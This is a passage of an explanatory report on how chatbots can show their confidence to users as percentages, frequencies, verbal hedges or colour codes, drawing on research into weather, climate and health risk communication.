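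Hill and colleagues recorded reactions and preferences but didn't test understanding. They also acknowledge that they may have been looking for persuasive formats rather than informative ones, because they wanted people to see 16% as high. A red zone that starts at 10% conveys both the risk and somebody's judgement about when to worry.

Medical thresholds for further investigation can be much lower than lay users would probably guess. *Online Decision Support Tool for Personalized Cancer Symptom Checking in the Community* (Nieroda, Lophatananon and colleagues, 2018) presents a website that estimates the chance that a symptom comes from cancer. British guidelines recommend further investigation once that chance exceeds 3%. The 39 members of the public and 20 health practitioners who gave feedback wanted a picture showing the people affected together with the whole population at risk. Such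 a picture would show the reference class, but the faces in the Australian study did too and still confused people.

The likely mistake with AI confidence is to be reassured by a number that sounds high. 85% would be a good mark in most exams, but the buyer of the part that cost 200 needed at least 95% to justify skipping the phone call. A comparison might help, as it did with heart disease. If the chatbot is usually right 97% of the time about dishwasher parts, 85% looks like a warning. Even 97% may be too low when a mistake would be expensive. LeClerc (2014) explains in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that people sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk at all. A buyer who ignored the remaining 3% would skip a phone call costing 10 even when a mistake would cost 1,000, accepting an expected loss of 30 to save 10.

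### Frequencies and numeracy

Writing "85 out of 100" instead of "85%" is an obvious way to supply the reference class. Whether this helps seems to depend on the task. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, reviews evidence that patients and doctors understand risks better as frequencies, but notes that much of it comes from tasks that required comparing risks. When people made a decision from a single forecast, frequencies and percentages worked equally well. The dishwasher buyer likewise has only one answer and one score. Someone choosing among three candidate parts with different scores might benefit more from frequencies.

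For AI advice in particular, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, consider the evidence for frequencies inconclusive, citing a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues. A direct comparison from the same year points the same way. Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, asked 86 people to imagine a retirement village that had bought an AI to predict which residents were at risk of heart disease. For each of four residents, participants went through these steps:

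1. They read a description and guessed whether the person was at risk.
2. They saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept it.
3. They saw how confident the AI was, and rated the prediction again.

One group of 29 saw only a percentage, such as "90% confident". Another group of 28 also saw the record behind it, such as 180 correct predictions (90%) for 200 similar residents. The format made almost no difference to acceptance, which rose by an average of 0.15 points in the first group and 0.10 in the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

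The size of the percentage mattered much more. Across the two groups, acceptance rose by 0.50 points when the AI was 90% confident and fell by 0.25 when it was 65% confident. The fall suggests that participants had assumed the AI was more than 65% reliable before they saw a number. Their reaction is sensible if the 65% is accurate. But participants only rated how likely they were to accept a prediction. Zukerman and Maruf didn't examine whether the confidence scores helped them accept more correct predictions and fewer wrong ones.

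Acceptance in the frequency group also varied with the size of the record, rising by 0.43 points when it covered 200 residents and falling by 0.23 when it covered 20. Such caution is reasonable, since 18 correct predictions out of 20 are weaker evidence of 90% reliability than 180 out of 200, and a percentage alone doesn't show the difference. However, the effect didn't appear in a third group of 29 people, who saw the percentage first and the frequency afterwards. This group strongly preferred the frequency, choosing it as the better aid to decisions in 90 of 116 judgements and the plain percentage in 10. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the frequency version was longer, included the percentage and always came second. Still, people may much prefer one format and act in nearly the same way on both.

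Zukerman and Maruf found that numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, had no significant effect on how participants' ratings changed. But participants assessed their own numeracy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 6, so the study revealed little about people who struggle with numbers. Grounds looked for such people in three experiments on weather decisions. More numerate participants made better decisions with numerical forecasts, but seeing the numbers didn't make any group's decisions substantially worse. In a final analysis that left out other characteristics, more numerate participants made better decisions with every kind of forecast. Numeracy may therefore help people weigh costs and risks in general, as well as read a percentage.

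Some Australian general practitioners were less encouraging, telling Hill and colleagues that patients don't respond well to figures and charts. The doctors saw patients every day, but they were judging how well people like numbers, whereas Grounds measured the decisions people made with them. But Grounds also cites research in which less numerate people understood more and made better decisions when they saw less information. A designer could reasonably show everyone one percentage, but should be careful about adding more figures to explain it.

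### What chatbot users make of "85% confident"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied these questions in *When Should I Trust This?* through interviews, a survey and an experiment with chatbot users. All the participants lived in the United States and already used AI regularly. In March 2025, the researchers interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 for an hour each. They showed the interviewees designs for a conversation about a drug's side effects, in which one reply had a high confidence rating and the next had a low one. One design gave the ratings as 85% and 30%.

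Everyone interviewed wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview. The table shows how four of their interpretations apply to the dishwasher answer.

| Reading of "85% confident" | What the buyer would conclude | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 85 in 100 answers like this are right | Weigh the cost of a phone call against the cost of a mistake |
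| The share of the answer that is right | Most of the reply is right, but some details are wrong | Look for the wrong details |
| How closely the answer follows its source | The reply largely matches a catalogue page | Read the catalogue |
| Proof that the chatbot has checked | Someone or something has already confirmed the fit | Order the part |

Unlike the readings of the rain forecast, these readings of a confidence percentage lead people to act differently. The last is the most dangerous, because people take the score as a reason not to check the answer, when it should help them decide whether to check. One participant said that if the chatbot was very confident, it must have double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that." But computing a score from token probabilities or repeated answers doesn't involve double-checking in that sense.

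Another participant came close to the intended use, saying that confidence could show "how much research I should put in myself", which is the reasoning behind the checking rule. The same person wanted 100% for a question about a drug, a figure that an accurate display could rarely give. Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague unless the chatbot explained how it had calculated them, and many also wanted to see the sources. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common these readings are, but each occurs among regular users of AI.

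Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, propose a game to test how people's trust and reliance change when confidence scores lead them to recognize that an AI is aware of its own capabilities. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees made much the same inference, saying it was good to know that the system could recognize whether it was accurate. Scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones would give that impression without justifying it.

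In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults who used AI at least monthly. Most considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%) or money (72%), compared with 59% for everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking an answer, along with comparing several chatbots. They more often searched online, looked at the chatbot's sources or read what other people had written. They might still use a rating shown on the screen. Users have to think of asking for one, and a search offers evidence they can judge for themselves.

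The experiment, in June 2025, was much larger, with 5,151 adults. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's reply for at least 30 seconds. The reply was about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. The wrong reply about the plant, for example, recommended watering it every day. Some people saw no confidence or source information. Others saw one of these additions:

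- a small label reading high or low confidence;
- the same label in a more prominent bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons for the sources;
- icons for the sources, with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of replies at 3.77 on average when the display showed high confidence and at 3.62 when it showed low confidence. That gap is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. In the same analysis, correct replies also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the display influenced people's ratings about as much as whether the reply was correct.

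The experiment can't show whether confidence displays help people tell right replies from wrong ones, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the reply was right. High confidence made replies look more accurate, and this effect didn't differ significantly between right and wrong replies. This could lead to overreliance, but participants made no decision, so the researchers measured perceptions rather than reliance.

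Percentages also led to slightly less initial trust than the small labels or the source icons, with differences again around 0.13 to 0.16 of a standard deviation. People might have found "30%" harsher than "low confidence", although there was no sign of this in the accuracy ratings. Lower trust isn't a fault in itself, especially when half of the replies were wrong. In the interviews, though, most people said they preferred percentages.

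The participants then learned whether the reply was right. After that, the type of display made no significant difference to trust, but the reply's correctness made a difference of nearly two standard deviations. Averaged over right and wrong replies, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer cautious scores. They also suggest that confidence displays worked less well for the medical question, but in their analysis of the accuracy ratings, the effect of high versus low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

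The effects may be small because each person saw one score and had nothing to compare it with, much like the Australian consumers who saw a bare 16%. Zukerman and Maruf's participants saw both 90% and 65% over four predictions, and their ratings on a seven-point scale changed by 0.75 points more for the higher score. The experiments differ in other ways too. Zukerman and Maruf asked for a rating immediately before and after showing the score, which probably drew attention to it. But regular chatbot users would also see many scores, so an experiment with one screenshot may underestimate how much they would come to respond to them.

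### Lay people can use probabilities in weather forecasts

The best evidence that lay people can act sensibly on percentages comes from Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues. Most forecasts other than the chance of rain give a single value. Joslyn explains in the university's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that a forecast of 53 degrees suggests certainty, when 53 is the middle of a range of perhaps 49 to 56. Her group wanted to know whether people make better decisions when the forecast includes the uncertainty.

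In the task Grounds describes, participants decide over a series of trials whether to spend part of a limited budget on salting roads. If they don't salt and the temperature drops below freezing, they pay a severe penalty. Some participants see only a temperature, while others also see the probability of freezing. As with the dishwasher purchase, the best decision is to salt the roads if the expected penalty is greater than the cost of the salt.

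Salting had an invented cost of 1,000, and not salting before a freeze carried a penalty of 5,000, so participants should have salted whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20%. They couldn't tell from a forecast of 34°F whether the chance was 10% or 30%. They could guess that colder forecasts meant more danger, and they salted more often as the probability rose even when they couldn't see it. Their most common mistake was not salting when they should have.

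Participants who saw probabilities made better decisions by several measures and trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt the roads improved decisions when it came with a probability, but not when it came with only a temperature. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, found that probabilities helped more as the forecasts became less accurate. Summarizing this work, Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that numbers help people tell when precautions are needed, and that the benefit doesn't depend on higher education. The probabilities did more than make people cautious, because caution alone would have led them to salt more often on safe nights too.

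These results are compatible with the confusion about rain, because participants in the salt task didn't have to define a probability. They only had to take more precautions when it was higher and learn roughly how high it should be before they acted. This is encouraging for AI confidence displays, but there are several reasons to doubt that people would do as well with them.

Freezing is a clearly defined event, and people can check a thermometer the next morning. A chatbot's answer may contain many claims, and a user may never find out whether they were all true. People in the salt task also knew the costs and penalties, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a pension may not know how much harm a wrong answer could do.

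People have also had much more practice with weather forecasts. *Not as gloomy as we thought* cites a survey of 1,520 Americans in which 96% used them, at an average of almost four a day. New York's mass media have reported chances of rain since 1965. Not everyone has learned what the number means from that practice, since Gigerenzer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2) between lifetime exposure and choosing the correct interpretation. But people may have learned how to act on it. A new chatbot user has no such experience, and what someone learns about one system's 85% may not apply to another's.

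LeClerc notes that forecast probabilities are also increasingly reliable because meteorologists can run many simulations and compare them with the weather that follows. AI scores are less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the search test were overconfident, so a user who applied the checking rule to them perfectly would skip many checks worth making.

Finally, the two kinds of percentage usually describe opposite outcomes. A forecaster gives the chance of an event that calls for action, such as ice on the road, while an AI confidence score gives the chance that no action is needed. The display could instead tell the buyer "15% chance that this is the wrong part". Such changes of wording can affect choices. LeClerc recounts an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms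 of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain over a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22% preferred the certain outcome. Choosing between these programmes is different from deciding whether to phone the manufacturer, so it is hard to predict whether the new wording would make the buyer more or less likely to call. But a designer who wants to borrow from weather forecasting could test a display that gives the chance of an error.

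## Do words such as "fairly sure" work better than numbers?

The chatbot could tell the dishwasher buyer "I'm fairly sure this part fits" instead of "85% confident". People talk to each other this way, and the buyer doesn't have to wonder what the 85% is a percentage of. But the buyer has to guess how sure "fairly sure" is. Psychologists call such expressions verbal probability phrases, and decades of research show that different people interpret the same phrase very differently. A language model may also use a phrase differently from the person who reads it.

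### How likely is "very likely"?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a fixed set of probability phrases and publishes a definition of each. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 people from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability it was meant to convey. Some saw only the sentences, some could also open a table of the IPCC's definitions, and others saw a range of percentages beside every phrase, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one.

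| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median estimate without a range in the text | Median estimate with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, people's estimates leaned towards 50%. The effect was strongest for "very unlikely", for which the median estimate was the same as for "unlikely". Half the sentences with those two phrases contained a second negative (for example, "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not" become more frequent), which may have confused people. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

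Answers also varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and neither age, sex nor attitudes to climate change consistently explained the differences. The median for "very likely" was 86%, close to the buyer's 85%, and the cheaper part was worth ordering without a phone call only at 80% or above. If buyers read the phrase as these participants did, at least a quarter of them would make a phone call that the score doesn't justify.

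Putting the range beside the phrase reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Access to the table of definitions helped less. Participants also gave the lowest and highest values they thought each phrase allowed, and the share of these intervals that fell entirely within the definitions rose only from 6% to 14%. A help page explaining what a chatbot means by "very likely" would therefore probably achieve little, even if users opened it.

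The same problem occurs in other languages. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the phrases on 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Budescu (2016) summarizes the almost 11,000 responses in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Every group read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding the numerical ranges to the phrases made readings more alike across languages.

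Budescu also describes how the researchers asked Americans what the phrases mean in daily life and set new boundaries for the definitions to match. About 40% of Australian and British readings fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This was an improvement, but most readings still fell outside the definitions.

How people read a phrase also depends on the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a common or serious event. For example, "possible" deafness seemed more likely than "possible" insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. Speakers often soften bad news, and listeners seem to allow for that. They may make the same allowance for a chatbot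 that isn't softening anything.

### When a model chooses the phrase

The IPCC's authors at least work from a shared definition. A chatbot that writes "very likely" on its own has no such rule, so the phrase means only what the record of its answers shows. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared that record with people's readings. For the human side, they combined earlier psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases, each with an average of 336 ratings. For the models, they proceeded in three steps:

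1. They prompted each model to include uncertainty phrases in its answers.
2. They recorded which phrases came with right answers and which with wrong ones.
3. They fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers predicted correctness as well as possible.

Here are some of the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a set of science questions.

| Phrase | People's average reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
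|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Confident | 90% | 84% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

Suppose the buyer's chatbot used "very likely" as GPT-4o apparently did. A typical English-speaking buyer would read it as 85%, expect to lose 7.5 by ordering the part that costs 50, and order it. The true expected loss would be about 32, more than three times the cost of a phone call, but neither the buyer nor the designer would see anything wrong with the chatbot's sentence.

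The exact values may be unreliable. A value of 0% for "likely" would mean that answers with that word were always wrong, but it probably reflects a handful of mistakes. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received the same value, another sign that there was little data. But Duan and colleagues also used the human readings to predict which answers were right, which is roughly what a careful reader would do. These predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.41, so trusting the phrases was worse than guessing at random.

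A model's confidence phrases could still be useful if it used them consistently, since designers could translate them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they calculated the average consistency of the model's repeated answers when it used that phrase, then checked how well that average predicted consistency on new questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 11 points on questions of the same kind and 26 points on questions of other kinds. A designer who used trivia questions to estimate how much confidence GPT-5's "I think" reflects could be badly wrong about medical questions.

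Different phrases also tended to have similar levels of consistency behind them. For most models, the ranking of phrases seemed to stay much the same across tasks, partly because the researchers counted "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore probably more informative to a reader than which hedge it uses.

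Chatbots often don't hedge unless someone tells them to. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

Developers can give a phrase such as "fairly sure" a definite meaning within the system by computing a confidence score first and then using a fixed rule to choose the phrase. People may still read the phrase differently.

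### What readers learn from a model's explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well a model's wording conveys its confidence to people. Their 301 participants lived in the United States, and most had no special knowledge of the subjects. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. The researchers measured the models' confidence using token probabilities, which participants never saw.

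In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the second, another 179 people did the same with explanations that the researchers had varied in two ways:

- **Confidence.** The explanation opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or a close variant.
- **Length.** It was long, short, or only the phrase and the answer. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

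The table compares the models' scores with readers' estimates. Its last row uses only answers from the second experiment whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| Source of the estimate | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's token probabilities | AUC 0.75, ECE 0.10 | AUC 0.75, ECE 0.15 | AUC 0.78, ECE 0.14 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | AUC 0.59, ECE 0.26 | AUC 0.60, ECE 0.29 | AUC 0.59, ECE 0.17 |
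| Readers of matched wording | AUC 0.69, ECE 0.15 | AUC 0.65, ECE 0.23 | AUC 0.69, ECE 0.11 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate, because the researchers included an unusually large share on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o-mini got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, and readers had no way of knowing this. But the selection doesn't explain why readers found it so hard to tell right answers from wrong ones.

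In the second experiment, the phrases strongly affected readers' confidence, which was highest after "I am sure", lower after "I am somewhat sure", and lowest after "I am not sure". Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation.

Longer explanations did not help participants find the errors. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence. Length therefore works as an unintended signal of confidence. If a chatbot adds three paragraphs of fitting instructions to a part number, the buyer may be surer of the number even if they contain no evidence for it.

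The results for matched wording come from a simulation in which Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match at 65% or below, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%. In the remaining cases, the gap in discrimination was narrower for all three models, and readers of GPT-4o-mini's answers were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which were too low.

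However, the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. When they averaged over every possible pair of cut-offs for GPT-3.5, including some poor ones, the AUC was 0.65 and the ECE 0.20. A little over half of the improvement remained. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, so it is also unclear how people would respond to one. They might learn to pay more attention to its phrases than these participants did.

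Matched wording helped people recognize doubtful AI answers, but their own accuracy did not improve, since they had no better answers to replace them with. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered the questions themselves after seeing the AI's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. The dishwasher buyer, by contrast, can call the manufacturer to check.

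### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could check any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In one of these groups, the AI never hedged. In the other two, it hedged on half of its answers, using the first person in one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal wording in the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

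Participants got 64% of the questions right when the AI never hedged, 73% with first-person hedges and 68% with impersonal ones. Only the first-person group did significantly better than the group that saw no hedges. The group without AI got 74% right, so on these questions people would have done at least as well without the AI.

The overall figures combine gains in participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong with losses when it was right. This table shows how often participants were correct in each case.

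| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

In both groups, hedges reduced overreliance on wrong answers but caused some underreliance on right ones. The impersonal hedges had a larger effect on the answers they accompanied, but the first-person group did better overall, partly because its members were also more careful with wrong answers that had no hedge. The occasional "I'm not sure" may have made them warier of the system in general. But this breakdown was exploratory and the groups may have differed by chance, so it is too early to recommend first-person hedges over impersonal ones to designers.

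Hedges that appeared at random could raise accuracy because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. A first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedges stop helping once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough estimates from uncertain figures, but most current chatbots probably exceed both on everyday questions, so their hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers to improve accuracy.

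Participants who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the doubt on the AI's limitations (21% against 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to think that the question was hard or that the sources conflicted (52% against 41%). A buyer who reads "it's unclear whether this part fits" might conclude that nobody knows, and see no point in phoning to check. However, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again. A few participants suspected that the hedges were there to avoid liability, which could lead them to ignore a real warning.

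Small changes in wording may also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that began with different phrases. Reliance was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". It was also 68% for "I would answer it's", which doesn't express a level of confidence. All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" might therefore reflect only four judgements, but the gap between either phrase and "not sure" is too large to dismiss.

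### Words, numbers or both?

One argument for words is that people find them natural. According to Budescu, people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, partly because an exact number can suggest more precision than they have. This concern is reasonable for AI scores, some of which are based on only ten repeated answers. Words also fit easily into a reply that makes several claims, such as "The DP-740 very likely fits, but I'm not sure about the price."

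Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to prefer words, while listeners tend to prefer numbers. Someone asking a chatbot for advice is a listener, and most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages. Numbers can suggest false precision, but rounding them to multiples of five partly remedies this because people usually take such numbers as approximate. For example, "85%" suggests less precision than "87%" does.

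Numbers are also easier to compare. A buyer can see that a part at 85% is a safer choice than one at 75%, but may not know whether "probably" is stronger than "likely". The checking rule also needs a number. "Very likely" could describe both 82% and 94%, so someone whose limit lies between them can't use it to decide whether to check.

Few studies directly compare words with numbers in AI answers. Warren and colleagues' large experiment compared percentages with short labels only for their effect on people's perceptions, and it tested full sentences only together with source icons.

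The evidence from climate reports favours using words and numbers together. Budescu recommends always giving a range beside the phrase, and narrowing it when the evidence allows. In the Illinois experiment, readers who saw a narrow range for "very likely" gave intervals about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the IPCC's range. The experiment tested how people understood the phrases rather than what they did next, so it is still a reasonable guess that using both would help people make decisions about AI advice.

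For the dishwasher part, the chatbot could write "very likely fits (80–90%)" if its record supported that range. The whole range meets the 80% threshold for buying the cheaper part but falls short of the 95% threshold for the expensive one, so either buyer could act on it without working out what the chatbot means by "very likely".

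## What do red, amber and green tell people?

A coloured dot is quicker to take in than "very likely fits (80–90%)", and most people already know what traffic lights mean. A traffic-light display assigns colours by comparing each confidence score with fixed cut-offs. For example, a designer might choose green for scores of 80% and above, amber for 50% up to 80%, and red for anything lower. The dishwasher buyer's 85% would then appear as a green dot.

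### What a cut-off does to a score

The table applies these invented cut-offs to five scores. It gives the expected loss from ordering each part without checking, and the better choice when a phone call costs 10.

| Score | Colour | Part that costs 50 | Part that costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | green | 0.5, order | 2, order |
| 85% | green | 7.5, order | 30, call |
| 80% | green | 10, either | 40, call |
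| 79% | amber | 10.5, call | 42, call |
| 55% | amber | 22.5, call | 90, call |

The display shows both 80% and 99% as green, even though the expected loss for the expensive part is twenty times higher at 80%. It also gives 79% and 80% different colours, which exaggerates the small difference between them.

Colour also suggests what to do. People have learned from traffic lights that green means go, so a buyer may well take a green dot as permission to order. Ordering is the right choice for the cheaper part, but for the expensive one only if the score is at least 95%.

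Suppose the scores are calibrated and the green answers are spread evenly between 80% and 100%. A buyer of the expensive part who orders on every green dot loses 20 per answer on average. Phoning every time would cost only 10. A buyer who could see the percentages would phone only when the score was below 95%, for an average cost of 8.75. Seeing only the colour therefore costs a buyer who always phones just 1.25 more per answer, but treating green as an instruction to order costs twice as much as phoning every time.

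The checking rule shows whom a cut-off suits. If green starts at $t$, then even the weakest green answer is worth accepting as long as

$$\frac{L}{c}\le\frac{1}{1-t}$$

where $L$ is the cost of a mistake and $c$ the cost of a check, as before.

| Green starts at | A mistake can cost at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as much as a check |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The 50% cut-off comes from a car-search experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). A score of 0.55 was green there but would be amber with the cut-offs above. If these scores were true probabilities, that green would suit only people for whom a mistake is at most a little over twice as bad as having to check, which is true of few car buyers.

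Other users need much stricter cut-offs. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays token probabilities to people who can't program, such as a compliance officer who has to certify whether a model invents medical claims. No single cut-off could suit both that officer and someone looking for a dishwasher pump. A designer could let users enter how serious a mistake would be and adjust the colours to match, but many users wouldn't know what to enter.

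### Colours in health risk reports

Medical researchers have used colour mainly to stop people from dismissing a risk that sounds low, as with the red-zone thermometer in the Australian focus groups. *Improving bone mineral density reporting to patients* (Edmonds, Cram and colleagues, 2014) compared coloured pictures for a similar purpose. The researchers interviewed 142 people aged 50 or over at two American clinics, 78% of them college educated. Each participant saw four pictures of the same 21% chance of breaking a bone within ten years. American guidelines class a risk of 20% or more as high.

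| Picture | Chosen as favourite | How participants read the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bar with colours that blend into each other | 37% | About half said moderate |
| Rectangle with separate green, yellow and red bands | 24% | 62% said high, 23% very high |
| 100 faces, 21 of them red and frowning | 22% | 75% said low |
| Arrow with three colour bands of equal width | 17% | 72% said high |

The picture people liked best was one of the worst at showing that the risk was high. Edmonds and colleagues blame its blended colours, which changed from orange to red slightly above the 20% line, so 21% still looked moderate. Sharp edges between the bands worked better. One participant said that "without the color I would assume 21% is low".

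The sharp boundary between colours is therefore useful for passing on a guideline. Doctors had already decided that patients should start to worry at 20%, and the colour conveyed that decision. A chatbot would need a similar agreed threshold for when to check an answer, but no one can set one without knowing what the user has at stake.

The results are also a reason not to choose a display by asking people which one they like. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) similarly conclude that people choose a format for statistical information in general mostly because it is attractive, rather than because they understand it well.

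Green may also reassure people too much. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) showed six members of the British public scales in green, orange and red for the risk of dying from the disease. Participants found the colours easy to understand, but two remarked without prompting that others could misinterpret them. One said that green "could make people think that they don't need to worry". The sample is too small to show how common that reaction is, but the reaction resembles the reading of "85% confident" as proof that the chatbot has already checked.

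Freeman and colleagues concluded that colours signal what people should regard as a high or low risk. They expected colour to strongly influence how people interpreted the numbers, so they left it out of their later surveys. They also point out that it is difficult to sort risks into categories automatically, because the same added risk of death means something very different to a 9-year-old and a 90-year-old. In their first survey, most of the 500 participants said they would rather hear their risk from a doctor as a precise number than as a category such as "low". Some interviewees favoured categories, either to help people who struggle with numbers or to persuade people to change their behaviour.

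### Do colours change choices?

Most of this research measured what people liked or understood. The Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studied how to communicate risk, also looked at decisions. It tested risk matrices, the grids organizations use to rank risks by likelihood and severity, usually with a colour for each cell. People were biased towards choices that moved a risk from one colour to another. A manager with this bias might pay to move a risk from just inside red to just inside amber when the same money would buy a larger reduction within red.

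Highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias. The Winton Centre recommends avoiding colour in risk matrices when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. If the bias carries over to AI advice, a buyer comparing two pumps might pay extra for one shown at 81% confidence over one at 79%, because only the first is green. The same buyer might see no reason to prefer 98% to 81%, since both are green.

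Colour doesn't always make people more cautious, however. In the three experiments in *Transparent Risks*, participants decided whether to evacuate from a hypothetical wildfire. They were less likely to choose to leave when a map showed the risk than when words described it, especially if the map used transparency to represent the level of risk. Maps differ from coloured dots in many ways, and more evacuation isn't necessarily better. But the results are a reason to test a visual warning against plain words before assuming it will be more forceful.

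The colour red also doesn't seem to have a dependable effect of its own. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on colour, attention and decisions, found mixed results. For instance, of 50 results on whether seeing red before a test harms performance, 28 showed no effect and seven were mixed. A red dot beside an AI answer probably works because people know what it stands for, so designers can't rely on the colour alone to convey the message.

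### Colour blindness and the need for a second cue

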